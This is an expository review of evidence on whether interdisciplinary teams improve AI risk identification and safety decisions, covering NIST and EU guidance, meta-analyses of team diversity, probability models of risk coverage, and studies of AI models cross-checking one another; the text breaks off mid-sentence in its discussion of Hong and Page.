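# Do interdisciplinary teams improve AI risk identification and safety decisions?

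## What is claimed for interdisciplinary teams, and how it can be tested

An interdisciplinary team is a group of people trained in different fields who must produce one joint result. In AI risk work, a machine-learning engineer, a microbiologist, a lawyer and a psychologist might work together on how a system could cause harm and whether the company should release it. Standards bodies and AI developers often recommend such teams because AI systems can do harm in medicine, law, security and private life, and nobody trains in all of those areas. This reasoning does not establish whether such a team does better than an equally able team of similar specialists.

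The recommendation covers two tasks. Risk identification means listing the ways a system could cause harm, before anyone ranks or acts on them. A safety decision is a choice to release, delay, restrict or change a system because of its risks. A team could be good at one task and poor at the other, so evidence that a team lists many risks does not show that it makes good decisions.

### The claim in the standards

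The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with outcomes that an organisation should reach. Two of the outcomes concern who is on a team. Under Map 1.2, the people who establish the context of a system should "reflect demographic diversity and broad domain and user experience expertise". The organisation should document their participation and prioritise interdisciplinary collaboration. Under Govern 3.1, a diverse team (one with "diversity of demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds") should inform decisions about risk throughout the system's life. NIST's reason is that diverse teams share ideas and assumptions more openly, which can "create opportunities to surface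 problems and identify existing and emergent risks".

The European counterpart is the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting had about 5 to 15 companies in mind, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Appendix 3.4 requires the teams that run model evaluations, which test what a model can do and tends to do, to "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge", meaning knowledge of the field in which the risk lies. The aim is a "holistic and multi-disciplinary" understanding. The appendix's indicative qualifications apply to individuals and include a relevant doctorate, authorship of an established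 evaluation method, or three years of work in a relevant field. A team of only security engineers could plausibly meet the requirement for the risk of cyberattacks.

NIST attaches no reference to its sentence about diverse teams and emergent risks, and the European appendix cites no studies. That is ordinary for standards, but it means that neither text can be used as proof that the teams work. NIST does list five references under Map 1.2 in *Map*, a part of the online Playbook that accompanies the framework, but it doesn't tie any of them to a particular claim. Judging by their titles, four of the five are about involving users, communities and other stakeholders in design, not about the disciplines the staff trained in. NIST also suggests questions that an organisation can answer for its records. Several are about who was on the team or whom it consulted, but none is about whether the team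 found risks that another team would have missed.

### Kinds of diversity and kinds of team

Disciplinary diversity means differences in fields of training. Functional diversity means differences in jobs, such as engineering, design, sales and law, and demographic diversity means differences in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. NIST's *Audience* (2023) groups the first and last together when it recommends "demographically and disciplinarily diverse teams", but a team can easily have one kind of diversity without another. For example, six computer scientists from six countries differ demographically but share a discipline, and a product manager and a safety engineer do different jobs but may hold the same degree.

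Different kinds of diversity can also help in different ways. Someone who speaks a minority dialect may notice at once that a speech system fails on it, even without technical training. A toxicologist of any background contributes a method, such as how to judge whether a dose is dangerous. Findings about the sex ratio of company boards, or the mix of jobs in product teams, are therefore weak evidence on whether a developer should add a microbiologist to its testers. People often cite studies of one kind of diversity to support another, so the first thing to check in any such study is which kind it measured.

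The most important distinction among teams is between interdisciplinary and multidisciplinary work. Both draw on several fields, but members of a multidisciplinary team contribute separately and do little to merge their work. Suppose a team is assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The work is multidisciplinary if the biologist writes one chapter and the engineer another. It is interdisciplinary if the biologist identifies the laboratory step that usually defeats amateurs, and the engineer then designs a test of whether the model helps with that step. NIST uses both words without distinguishing them. In its *Appendix A*, specialists in human factors bring "multidisciplinary skills" that inform "interdisciplinary" diversity. Joint work requires meetings, a shared vocabulary and time, whereas separate contributions need little more than an editor.

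The members of a homogeneous team share a field of training. A cross-functional team combines people from different jobs within one company, who may or may not have different training. AI developers also name groups by their task. A red team attacks or probes a system to find its failures. A safety board is a standing group that reviews risks and advises on or decides what the developer does. A policy team writes and applies the developer's rules on use, safety and social impact. Any of these three groups can be homogeneous, multidisciplinary or interdisciplinary.

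### From knowledge to action

Several steps lie between a specialist's knowledge and a safer system. Team members know different things and share what they know. The group weighs this information and combines the members' judgements into one, such as a ranking or a probability. Someone then makes a decision, which they or others carry out.

Suppose a company is testing a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The pharmacist on the team knows that one brand name can stand for different drugs in different countries. For that knowledge to protect users, she has to mention it, and the engineers have to take it as seriously as the failures they found themselves. She and the engineers then have to estimate how often the confusion would mislead a user. An executive has to hold the launch or order a fix, and somebody has to build the fix. If any of these steps fails, users get the same chatbot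 that a team without a pharmacist would have shipped.

A gain at one step can therefore be lost at the next. In a hypothetical system with 100 real risks, the members of a homogeneous team might together know of 40 and mention nine in ten of them. An interdisciplinary team might know of 60 but mention only six in ten, because its members are less sure what their colleagues will understand or care about. Both teams would then discuss 36 risks.

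*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020), a review of why companies struggle to turn AI principles into practice, describes how such losses arise. It is better evidence that the losses exist than of how large they are. One cause is a "disciplinary divide". An engineer may reduce fairness to a single metric and overlook how a judge will use the resulting score, while a social scientist may see the wider problem but describe it in terms too complex and vague to act on. Another is the "many hands" problem, in which engineers feel responsible for the product and managers for revenue, while ethicists may have only an advisory role with no real say. NIST's guidance on Govern 3.1, in the copy at myctrl.tools, contains a similar warning that, without commitment from senior leaders, unstated incentives can override the benefits of a diverse team.

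Both standards leave decisions about risk to people other than the diverse team or the expert evaluators. Under Govern 3.1 the diverse team informs decisions, while Govern 2.3, in the same framework, makes executive leadership responsible for them. The European Commission's code describes an arrangement in which executives who run research or product development are also responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, with no such duties, supports and monitors the risk process. The code's requirement for domain knowledge applies to the evaluators, whose results these executives then have to read and use.

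### What counts as success

Researchers can compare teams using four main measures. The simplest is the number of distinct valid risks each team identifies. Researchers collect each team's list, merge the duplicates and have judges remove any risks that are impossible or irrelevant. This count treats trivial and lethal faults alike unless the judges also grade severity. The judges' training can also bias the test against interdisciplinary teams, since a panel of engineers may remove a legal risk it fails to recognise.

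Another approach is to plant faults in a system and count how many each team finds. This gives a direct estimate of coverage, the share of a system's real risks that a team finds. A team that finds 12 of 20 planted faults has an estimated coverage of 60%. The accuracy of the estimate depends on which faults are planted. If software engineers choose them, for example, software engineers will probably do well at finding them.

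When a team gives probabilities, researchers can check their accuracy with a common measure called the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The method requires numerical probabilities and events with a clear outcome, so researchers cannot use it when developers express a risk only as a word, such as "moderate" or "critical", as the European code allows.

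Later incidents are the measure closest to what people care about, but also the hardest to interpret. When a team finds a danger and gets it fixed, there is no incident to count. A widely used product will have more incidents than a little-used one with the same faults. The records are also poor. The code's drafters note that information leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed, and that some of it may be lost before the developer learns of the incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about "super intelligence" (SI) incidents, reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants. It lists areas for further work, including evidence collection, sharing incident information, and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

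The four measures also assess different steps. Counts and coverage test what members know and share, while Brier scores test how the group weighs evidence and combines its judgements. Only incidents reflect what someone decided and did, but they have so many other causes that the team's effect is hard to isolate.

### Why there is seldom an answer key

Researchers who plant faults in a system have a full list of right answers, but they seldom have one for real AI systems. People use general-purpose models in ways their makers did not plan, and NIST points out that those in charge of one stage of a system's life often cannot see the others. Schiff and colleagues argue that many harms come from several AI systems acting on society together over time, so a search of any single system would not find them. Other risks have not yet materialised. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose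 AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them. That is sensible for developers, but researchers have nothing to score a team against when a risk cannot be measured.

Researchers can partly test risk identification against existing lists. The European code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Scoring teams against that list, however, would reward them for repeating what regulators already know. It is harder to test whether teams can identify risks that nobody has listed. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks from AI foundation models* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop whose participants thought red teams were useful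 for known risks but limited for unknown or chronic ones. It also includes the opinion, based on discussion rather than measurement, that diverse perspectives are "essential" to a red team.

The overlap between two independent searches can be used to estimate how many risks both missed. Say one team finds 30 risks, another finds 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's risks. If it also found a third of all risks, there are 60 in total, and the two teams together have missed 20. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but two teams with the same training tend to have correlated errors, meaning that they overlook the same things. If their lists shared 18 risks instead of 10, the same calculation would give about 33 risks in total, of which the teams have found 32. The search would look almost complete, possibly because neither team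 knows where else to look.

### A fair comparison

Companies often create a mixed team by adding people. If five engineers find more risks after an ethicist joins them, the improvement may come from having a sixth person, so the fair comparison is with a team that adds a sixth engineer. Along with domain knowledge, the European code requires access to the model, computing budgets and time (at least 20 business days for most evaluations), any of which could also improve results by itself. Skill is harder to match, because a leading virologist and an average programmer differ in ability as well as field. A fair test assigns people to teams at random and gives each team the same number of people, the same hours and, as far as possible, the same level of ability.

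The test should also include a nominal group, in which people work alone and the researcher then pools their results and deletes duplicates. This lets the researcher separate the value of different knowledge from the value of talking. The numbers below are invented counts of distinct valid risks.

| | Alone, lists pooled | Talking as a team |
|---|---|---|
| Four people from one field | 30 | 28 |
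| Four people from four fields | 42 | 34 |

A researcher who studied only the teams that talked would find a gain of 6 risks from mixing disciplines and recommend interdisciplinary teams. The pooled lists show that different training adds 12 risks when people work alone, but discussion then reduces the mixed group's total by 8 and the similar group's by 2. For listing risks, this company would do best to hire four different specialists, have them work separately and pay someone to merge their notes. It would still need a way to reach a joint decision.

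Experiments like this are demanding, and many studies of working teams instead record how diverse each team is and how well it performs, and report the correlation coefficient, r. For diversity x and performance y, with x̄ and ȳ as their averages over all the teams,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when more diverse teams tend to perform better, negative when they tend to perform worse, and zero when there is no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of the variation in performance that is associated with diversity, so an r of 0.1 corresponds to 1% and an r of 0.3 to 9%. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a team of above-median diversity has a 53% chance of above-median performance when r is 0.1, and a 60% chance when r is 0.3. Average correlations for team diversity tend to be near 0.1.

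An r measured in existing teams does not show that diversity caused the difference in performance. A rich company may hire more kinds of specialist and also test its products for longer, and the longer testing would make its teams look better even if their mix had no effect. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. If diversity helped a great deal in finding unfamiliar risks and hurt as much in making quick decisions, a study that combined the two could report an r of zero.

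## How much team diversity changes performance on average

*The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to average the correlations between diversity and performance. The researchers searched in 13 languages and collected 2,638 correlations from 615 reports. They left out most student teams, and studies whose typical team had fewer than 3 or more than 25 members. The paper is a registered report, so a journal accepted the plan before they began collecting data, which made it harder for them to choose tests that suited the results.

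They sorted diversity into three groups: demographic, job-related and cognitive. Job-related diversity covers people's functions and length of service. Cognitive diversity covers values, personality, intelligence, level of education and type of degree. The evidence closest to interdisciplinary teams is split because type of degree falls under cognitive diversity and function falls under job-related diversity.

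| Kind of diversity | Correlations | Average r | Middle 80% of true correlations | Successes per 100, more diverse v less diverse teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 2,638 | 0.024 | −0.167 to 0.215 | 51.2 v 48.8 |
| Demographic | 1,105 | 0.014 | −0.178 to 0.205 | 50.7 v 49.3 |
| Cognitive | 747 | 0.020 | −0.171 to 0.212 | 51.0 v 49.0 |
| Job-related | 786 | 0.042 | −0.150 to 0.233 | 52.1 v 47.9 |

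The last column translates r into success rates. Suppose that half of all teams are "more diverse" and half of all teams succeed. The more diverse teams then succeed at a rate of 50% plus half of r, and the others at 50% minus half of r. An r of 0.1 gives 55 successes against 45 in every 100. (For bell-curve measurements cut at the median, it gives about 53 against 47.)

Wallrich and colleagues decided in advance that a correlation had to exceed 0.1, or 1% of the variation in performance, to be of interest. All the average correlations were positive and statistically distinguishable from zero, but clearly below that threshold. The largest, for job-related diversity, corresponds to less than 0.2% of the variation. The researchers accept that readers may prefer another threshold. A lower one might suit safety work. If success means catching a fault that could kill people, catching 52 instead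 of 48 would be well worthwhile, provided that diversity caused the difference.

No single kind of diversity had an average above 0.1 either. The averages for gender, nationality, degree, function and tenure were small but statistically significant, while those for age, ethnicity, level of education and values were not. The authors suggest that degrees, functions and nationalities matter because they reflect different bodies of knowledge. They admit that gender and tenure don't quite fit this explanation.

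Individual results varied much more than the averages. If the true correlations for job-related diversity follow a bell curve, the range in the table implies that about 35% of them are above 0.1 and about 17% are below −0.1. The average therefore hides cases where mixed teams do noticeably worse as well as cases where they do much better. Most of the variation was between results from the same sample of teams, for which researchers might have measured several kinds of diversity or performance, so the results seem to have depended more on what was measured than on which teams were studied.

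### Where diversity helped more

Wallrich and colleagues looked for moderators, meaning conditions that make the link between diversity and performance stronger or weaker. None of the moderators they had registered in advance and were able to test explained at least 5% of the differences between results, the threshold they had set for a substantial moderator. Whether members depended heavily on one another's work made no significant difference, and neither did the year of the study. How long a team had been together had no consistent effect.

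Cognitive and job-related diversity had a more positive link with performance on complex tasks, although the averages stayed below 0.1. Complexity was judged by the education or professional expertise a task required, so professional sports counted as complex. This measure is a rough guide to whether a task resembles the search for unknown failures in an AI system.

Research and development teams are a closer match to teams working on AI safety. Their average correlation between diversity and performance was 0.058, against 0.020 for other teams. The average was 0.056 for creativity and innovation, against 0.020 for other outcomes. The higher correlations came mainly from job-related diversity in research teams, and from both job-related and cognitive diversity in creative work. Even a correlation of 0.058 amounts to only about 53 successes per 100 more diverse teams, against 47 per 100 less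 diverse ones. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the registered tests.

Wallrich and colleagues expected diversity to help more on tasks that need many ideas than on tasks that need one best answer. This was the comparison most relevant to AI risk, because identifying risks mostly requires many ideas, whereas a safety decision requires the group to settle on one answer. Only 268 of the 2,638 correlations came with a clear enough description of the task, and these showed no significant difference. A developer therefore can't use this evidence to claim that mixed teams have a bigger advantage in listing risks than in deciding what to do about them, though that is plausible.

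Job-related diversity had a more positive link with performance when people rated the performance than when researchers measured it objectively. With only objective measures included, the average link fell from 0.042 to 0.025, although that drop was not statistically significant. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from how people see mixed teams. Studies designed to test the effect of diversity also found stronger links than studies that recorded diversity only as background information.

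Several conditions that a manager could change remain untested because too few reports described whether the organisation valued diversity, whether members felt safe to speak up, whether they worked remotely, or how the team divided authority. The authors used national culture as a rough substitute for how teams divided authority, and found that diversity had a more positive link with performance in countries where people accept less inequality of power. This fits the idea that status affects whose knowledge a team uses, but countries differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

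### The earlier estimate for functional background

*Getting Specific About Demographic Diversity Variable and Team Performance Relationships* (Bell, Villado and colleagues, 2011), an older synthesis of 92 studies, was more favorable to mixed teams. It estimated a correlation of 0.10 between performance and diversity of functional background, meaning the kinds of job that members have done. The correlation was 0.16 for design and cross-functional teams. When diversity was measured as the variety of functional backgrounds, the correlation was 0.18 with creativity and innovation and 0.03 with efficiency. Variety in educational background had almost no correlation with overall performance, but a correlation of 0.23 with creativity and innovation. On these figures, a red team looking for unfamiliar failures would be a good place to mix disciplines.

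Wallrich and colleagues also found that functional diversity had a positive link with performance and that research and creative work benefited most, but the effects were smaller. The average for functional diversity was significantly below 0.1. The drop from 0.16 for design teams to 0.058 for research teams looks larger than it is, because the newer figure covers every kind of diversity. Bell and colleagues had found negative links for gender and ethnic diversity, while the newer averages were slightly positive for gender and not distinguishable from zero for ethnicity.

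The newer estimates deserve more weight because they draw on over eight times as many correlations, including many from dissertations, Chinese-language studies and papers that mentioned diversity only in passing. Wallrich and colleagues also warn that earlier syntheses tested many moderators on little data, so a good number of their positive findings were probably false. That concern applies more to the 2011 work's high figures for creativity than to its overall estimate for functional background.

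*Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness* (Qu, 2024), a synthesis of research on deeper traits such as ability and personality, found that cognitive ability had the most robust link with team performance. This held for the team's average ability and for the ability of its most and least able members. A developer that hires a weaker candidate only to add another discipline may therefore lose more than it gains. However, general ability does not replace specialist knowledge, and a brilliant programmer may still not know which step of a laboratory procedure is hard.

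### More to discuss, and more to divide the team

The best-known explanation for these weak averages is the categorization-elaboration model, which van Knippenberg, De Dreu and Homan proposed in *Work Group Diversity and Group Performance* (2004). The model combines two older ideas about how differences affect a team.

People with different knowledge have more to tell one another. If they exchange this information, question it and combine it, they can solve problems that no member could solve alone. In the model, this process is called information elaboration. But the same differences can also lead people to sort one another into "us" and "them", which psychologists call social categorization. This sorting does harm mainly when it leads to bias, such as distrust of the other group, because people then share less and pay less attention to what they hear.

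Suppose a lawyer joins five engineers who are reviewing an AI system before release. She knows how a court might treat a certain kind of harm, so the group has more to discuss. But if the engineers see her as someone from "legal" whose job is to block launches, they may answer her questions briefly, and she may stop asking them, so the team doesn't use what she knows. According to the model, any difference can start both processes, so one cannot assume that differences in training help and differences in age hurt.

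If the benefits and harms of diversity are about the same size, they would cancel out and leave an average effect near zero. That would explain the weak correlations, but researchers have rarely tested it. *Reviewing and Revisiting the Processes and Emergent States Underlying Team Diversity Effects* (Reinert, Buengeler and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 studies published since 2004. About 43% mentioned the interplay of social and informational processes in their introductions, but only 23% measured it. In 87% of the studies, the introduction, theory, model and measurements did not consistently follow the same logic.

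Reinert and colleagues also found that researchers disagreed about whether diversity produces reflexivity, a team's habit of discussing its aims and methods, or whether a team needs reflexivity before diversity can help. If diversity produces reflexivity, a manager can give a mixed team time and leave it to reflect, but if diversity helps only teams that reflect, the manager has to prompt the discussion.

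*It's about the process, not the product* (Traylor, Dinh and colleagues, 2024) is one of two syntheses that tested parts of the model directly. It combined 406 effects from 38,304 teams and found more social categorization in demographically diverse teams, but no support for a link between demographic diversity and information elaboration. This supports only the part of the model that predicts harm from diversity, and it doesn't settle the question for disciplinary diversity.

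Reineke, Steinmetz and Isidor's *Diversity, Team Mechanisms, and Performance* synthesized 218 studies of 37,192 teams, including studies of functional and educational diversity. Functional diversity had a correlation of 0.05 with information elaboration and 0.00 with social categorization, neither statistically significant. Educational diversity had no significant link with either process. If diversity helped teams through elaboration and harmed them through categorization, and these effects cancelled out, both links should have been visible. However, the test was less powerful than the total number of teams suggests, because only 11 studies covered functional diversity and elaboration. Their results were compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.08 to 0.18, so a modest benefit is still possible.

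The later steps of the model had stronger support. Reineke and colleagues found a correlation of −0.58 between social categorization and information elaboration, so more divided teams shared and discussed less information. Elaboration correlated with both rated performance (0.34) and objective performance (0.27). Many of the underlying studies asked team members about both their unity and their discussions, and people in a happy team may answer every question favourably. Even allowing for that, these links are far larger than any average link between diversity and performance. A developer would probably gain more by improving how its team discusses risks than by making the team more varied.

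### The price of crossing fields in science

Research papers allow a closer look at disciplines because they show which fields the work draws on. *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2017) studied almost 900 scientists at US research centres and their 32,000 published articles. Its measure of interdisciplinary research gave more weight to combining distant fields than to combining similar ones. Scientists who did more interdisciplinary research published fewer papers but received more citations.

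*Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (Leahey, 2017) reports that the biggest hurdle came before journal review, while researchers were planning, coordinating and conducting the work. The study included unpublished papers because the lower output could also have come from journal reviewers, who may struggle to judge work from outside their field. An AI safety team has no journal reviewers to satisfy, but it does have to plan and coordinate, so it would probably face the same hurdle. Under a fixed deadline, such as the 20 business days that the European code sets as a minimum for most evaluations, slower work could mean fewer tests.

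At a later US National Academies workshop, Leahey separated the distance between fields from the number of fields. The effects were larger when the fields were further apart. When she looked at the number of fields instead, the gain in citations was weaker and the loss of output disappeared. By analogy, a team of engineers and microbiologists should expect a larger loss of output, and perhaps a larger benefit, than a team that combines several branches of computer science.

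She also reported that interdisciplinary scientists' citations varied more from paper to paper. How much such variation matters for safety depends on how a company uses its teams. If several teams search for risks and the company combines their lists, one unusually good search can make up for a poor one. But when a single team has to approve a release, an unusually bad decision could let a dangerous system through.

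These studies provide stronger evidence that working across fields takes extra time than that it improves results. A paper that spans two fields has two groups of potential readers, so it may attract more citations without being more accurate. The measure of interdisciplinarity also describes the research rather than the team, since one scientist can write an interdisciplinary paper alone and people from several departments can write a narrow one.

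### What the averages can tell an AI developer

The evidence from management is an imperfect guide to AI safety work, partly because of how it measures performance. Top management teams account for 43% of the correlations in Wallrich and colleagues' data, and many of those studies judged a team by its company's financial results. Profits depend on so much else that even a very good team might barely affect them. The average correlation was 0.011 with company finances and 0.033 with other outcomes, so excluding the financial results raises the estimate only slightly. The other outcomes are mostly general performance, productivity and creativity, which seldom show how many real risks a team found.

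The usual measures of diversity also ignore whether anyone's knowledge fits the task. The most common one, the Blau index, accounts for 36% of the correlations. If p is the share of the team in each category, then

Blau index = 1 − Σp².

On Blau's index, a common measure of team diversity, a team of six engineers scores 0. A team of five engineers and a microbiologist scores 1 − (5/6)² − (1/6)², or about 0.28, and so does a team of five engineers and a salesperson. If the team is testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the microbiologist could be essential and the salesperson of little use. A study that relies on the index treats the two teams as equally diverse, so its results don't separate the effect of adding relevant expertise from the effect of adding any different background.

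An average r also measures only a straight-line relationship, in which each increase in diversity changes performance by the same amount. A team may gain a great deal from its first microbiologist and almost nothing from its fifth. Only 33 of the 534 English-language reports in the synthesis tested for a curved relationship. The most common prediction was that moderately diverse teams do best, but only one report properly tested whether performance fell at high levels of diversity.

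Most of the studies are also correlational. A company's wealth can make its mixed teams look better than they are, but companies may also give such teams their hardest problems, which would hide a benefit. The few experiments gave similar results, though mostly in artificial settings. Wallrich and colleagues argue that the weak correlations are still informative because a strong effect should normally produce a strong correlation.

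A small average may hide a large effect on some tasks. If diversity had a correlation of 0.3 with performance on one task in ten and none on the others, the average would be 0.03, close to what Wallrich and colleagues found. Bowers and colleagues (2000) reported a pattern that suggests this in an early synthesis of 13 studies, where teams with similar members did better on simple tasks and diverse teams did better on difficult ones. Finding risks in a new AI system is difficult, and it can require knowledge that engineers lack.

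Or team diversity may simply have little effect on performance. Researchers have spent decades looking for the conditions under which diverse teams excel. Yet in the largest dataset, average effects were below 0.06 even for research and creative tasks, the broad types of work with the most favourable results. Someone who expects a large effect in AI safety has to explain why it would be so much stronger there than in other research and development.

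The best available explanation is that a specialist may know something the task requires that nobody else on the team knows. This is narrower than the claim that diverse teams generally perform better, and the average effects provide little evidence for or against it. An experiment with planted faults could test it. If relevant knowledge matters, adding a microbiologist to a team of engineers should help the team find more of the biological faults but make little difference to how many software faults it finds. If the mixed team found no more of the biological faults than a team with an extra engineer, there would be much less reason to expect a large benefit for AI safety despite the small average effects.

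## When different specialists find risks that similar ones miss

A specialist adds to a team's search when she finds risks that her colleagues would probably have missed. The number she adds depends on how well they already cover her field and how often they all overlook the same risks. Simple probability can give rough estimates of both.

### The chance that somebody finds a risk

Suppose that each member of a team searches a system alone and someone then merges the lists. Member 1 finds a particular risk with probability p₁, and so misses it with probability 1 − p₁. The team misses the risk only if every member does. If the misses are independent, so that one member's miss makes another's neither more nor less likely, the chance that everyone misses the risk is the product of their separate chances. For a team of n people, the chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

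P(found) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Adding up this probability over every risk in the system gives the number of risks the team can expect to find. Dividing that sum by the total number of risks gives the team's expected coverage.

In this invented example, a system has 30 risks, ten each in security, biology and law. A specialist has a 0.6 chance of finding a risk in their own field and a 0.1 chance of finding one outside it. One team has three security engineers, and the other has a security engineer, a microbiologist and a lawyer. The three engineers find each security risk with probability 1 − 0.4³, or 0.936, and each other risk with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. In the mixed team, every risk is in one member's field and outside the other two members' fields, so the team finds each risk with probability 1 − (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 0.676.

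| Risks found | Three security engineers | Engineer, microbiologist and lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Security (out of 10) | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| Biology (out of 10) | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Law (out of 10) | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Total (out of 30) | 14.8 | 20.3 |

The mixed team finds 5.5 more risks than the three engineers, although its members are no better at searching. The engineers find fewer because they keep finding the same ones. The first engineer finds six security risks, the second adds 2.4 and the third adds about one. If a company already has two engineers, hiring a third raises the total number of risks found by about 2.6, while hiring a microbiologist raises it by about 5.8. It would take seven engineers to match the mixed team of three.

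The mixed team's lead depends on how many of the risks concern security. It finds fewer security risks than the engineers do, so the engineers find more risks overall if security accounts for more than about 61% of them. (If s is that share, the two teams find the same share of risks when 0.936s + 0.271(1 − s) = 0.676, which gives s = 0.609.) Likewise, if security faults account for more than about 61% of the harm the system could do, the engineers will catch more of that harm even if most of the risks lie elsewhere.

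The mixed team's lead also depends on how much collaboration reduces its members' chances of finding each risk. The two teams would find the same number of risks if it cut those chances by about 31%, to roughly 0.41 inside a member's field and 0.07 outside it, while the engineers' chances stayed the same. That would be a large reduction, even allowing for the extra time that work across fields takes.

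Mixing fields matters less when specialists can find many of the risks outside their own field. If the chance of finding such a risk were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the engineers would find 22.5 risks and the mixed team 24.1. An engineer might notice many of a chatbot's privacy problems without a lawyer's help, but would be much less likely to recognise a dangerous step in a virology protocol. On this reasoning, a developer should first recruit specialists in the fields where its existing staff would notice almost no risks.

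The formula leaves out any risk that nobody would find alone, such as one found only when a biologist's knowledge of laboratory work shapes an engineer's test. The two might find that risk by talking, but not by merging their separate lists. An interdisciplinary team could therefore do better than the formula predicts, provided that such risks are common enough to justify the time spent talking.

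### Correlated errors

People with the same training tend to have correlated errors, so their misses are seldom independent. Suppose two people each miss a risk with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is then

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each person misses a risk 40% of the time (m = 0.4) and their errors are independent, two people both miss it 16% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they both miss it 28% of the time. At a correlation of 1, they both miss it 40% of the time, the same as one person alone, so paying for the second search gains nothing.

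Colleagues' findings can be correlated even when the colleagues have nothing in common, because some risks are harder for everybody to see. If an engineer finds five of the same ten security risks with probability 0.9 and the other five with probability 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but three engineers now find 8.3 of the ten instead of 9.4. They find the easy risks several times over and still miss some of the hard ones. A calculation that uses only the average chance of finding a risk will therefore overstate how many risks the team will find.

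Correlated errors hurt the team of engineers much more than the mixed team. In the most extreme case, the person best placed to see a risk always finds it if anyone else does. The three engineers would then find 8 of the 30 risks, the same number as one engineer alone. The mixed team would still find 18, because it has a specialist in each field and relied little on people from other fields to find risks.

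*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the best evidence that people who build AI make correlated errors. The researchers asked roughly 400 machine-learning engineers to write an algorithm that predicted people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. About 80% came from a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. Each algorithm was then tested on 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, for a total of 8.2 million predictions. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the training data, the engineers' incentives, and whether the engineers received a reminder or technical advice about bias.

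The engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions removed more of the error than averaging two men's, because the predictions were just as accurate but the errors were less alike. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code, so a company that compared the engineers only one at a time would have seen no reason to mix them.

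This experiment concerns demographic diversity. All the participants were machine-learning engineers, so it does not measure what a lawyer or a microbiologist would add. The participants also worked alone, and the researchers formed pairs afterwards by averaging their output. The task was to predict a number, whereas a red team has to think of failures that nobody has specified. Even so, the experiment was a large randomised trial with objective scores, and it found correlated errors among people doing identical work. Differences in training could plausibly reduce that correlation further, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

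### AI models that check one another

Researchers can test the effect of mixed teams more cheaply with AI models than with people. They can run several copies of the same model, replace one with a different model, and keep the budget fixed. AI models also don't resent outsiders or defer to senior colleagues in quite the way people do, so these experiments come closer to testing correlated errors alone.

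*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested medical advice on 100 cases based on real questions from primary-care doctors to specialists. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. In the original version of the study, about 77% of the severely harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. The task is therefore a fair analogue of risk identification, where the worst mistake is often missing a risk.

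In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues compared several ways of combining leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model could review its own answer, review another model's answer, or merge several independent answers. Plans scored higher for covering appropriate actions and avoiding inappropriate ones, with more weight on severe harms. With the final reviewer and the number of models held constant, reviewing an answer from another company's model scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average than self-review. The researchers suggest that models from different companies make partly uncorrelated errors, which a reviewer can catch.

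The choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of models, and a carelessly ordered group could do worse than a single good model. Similarly, a company that adds a weak reviewer from another field to the end of its safety process could lose some of what the earlier reviewers found, especially if that person can delete their findings.

*EULER* (2026) compares AI agents working alone and together on mathematical problems with the same total budget. On average, a single agent solved 9.6 problems, several agents running on one model solved 11.1, and agents running on different models solved 12.8. Dividing up the work thus added 1.5 problems, and using different models added another 1.7. Of 13 solutions that passed verification, 10 involved at least one handoff between models. The mixed condition assigned proposing, criticising and verifying to different models, so part of the gain may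 have come from matching each model to a job it did well.

Both studies found that mixing models helped when the comparison group had the same resources, a control that most studies of human teams lack. It is hard to know how far this result applies to human teams. Leading models are generalists that learned from much of the same text, so they may differ less than a microbiologist and a lawyer do. Combining human specialists could therefore help more. But specialists also have to understand one another, while a model can easily pass all its working to the next model.

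### Does diversity beat ability?

So far, the specialists have been assumed to be equally able. A more ambitious claim is that a diverse group can outperform a group of the most able people. Hong and Page (2004) supported this claim with a computer simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, which advocates of mixed teams often cite as mathematical proof.

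The theorem compares two groups of the same size. One is a random draw from a pool of problem solvers, and the other consists of the best individuals from a larger random draw. If both numbers are large enough, the random group performs better with probability 1. The proof needs these assumptions:

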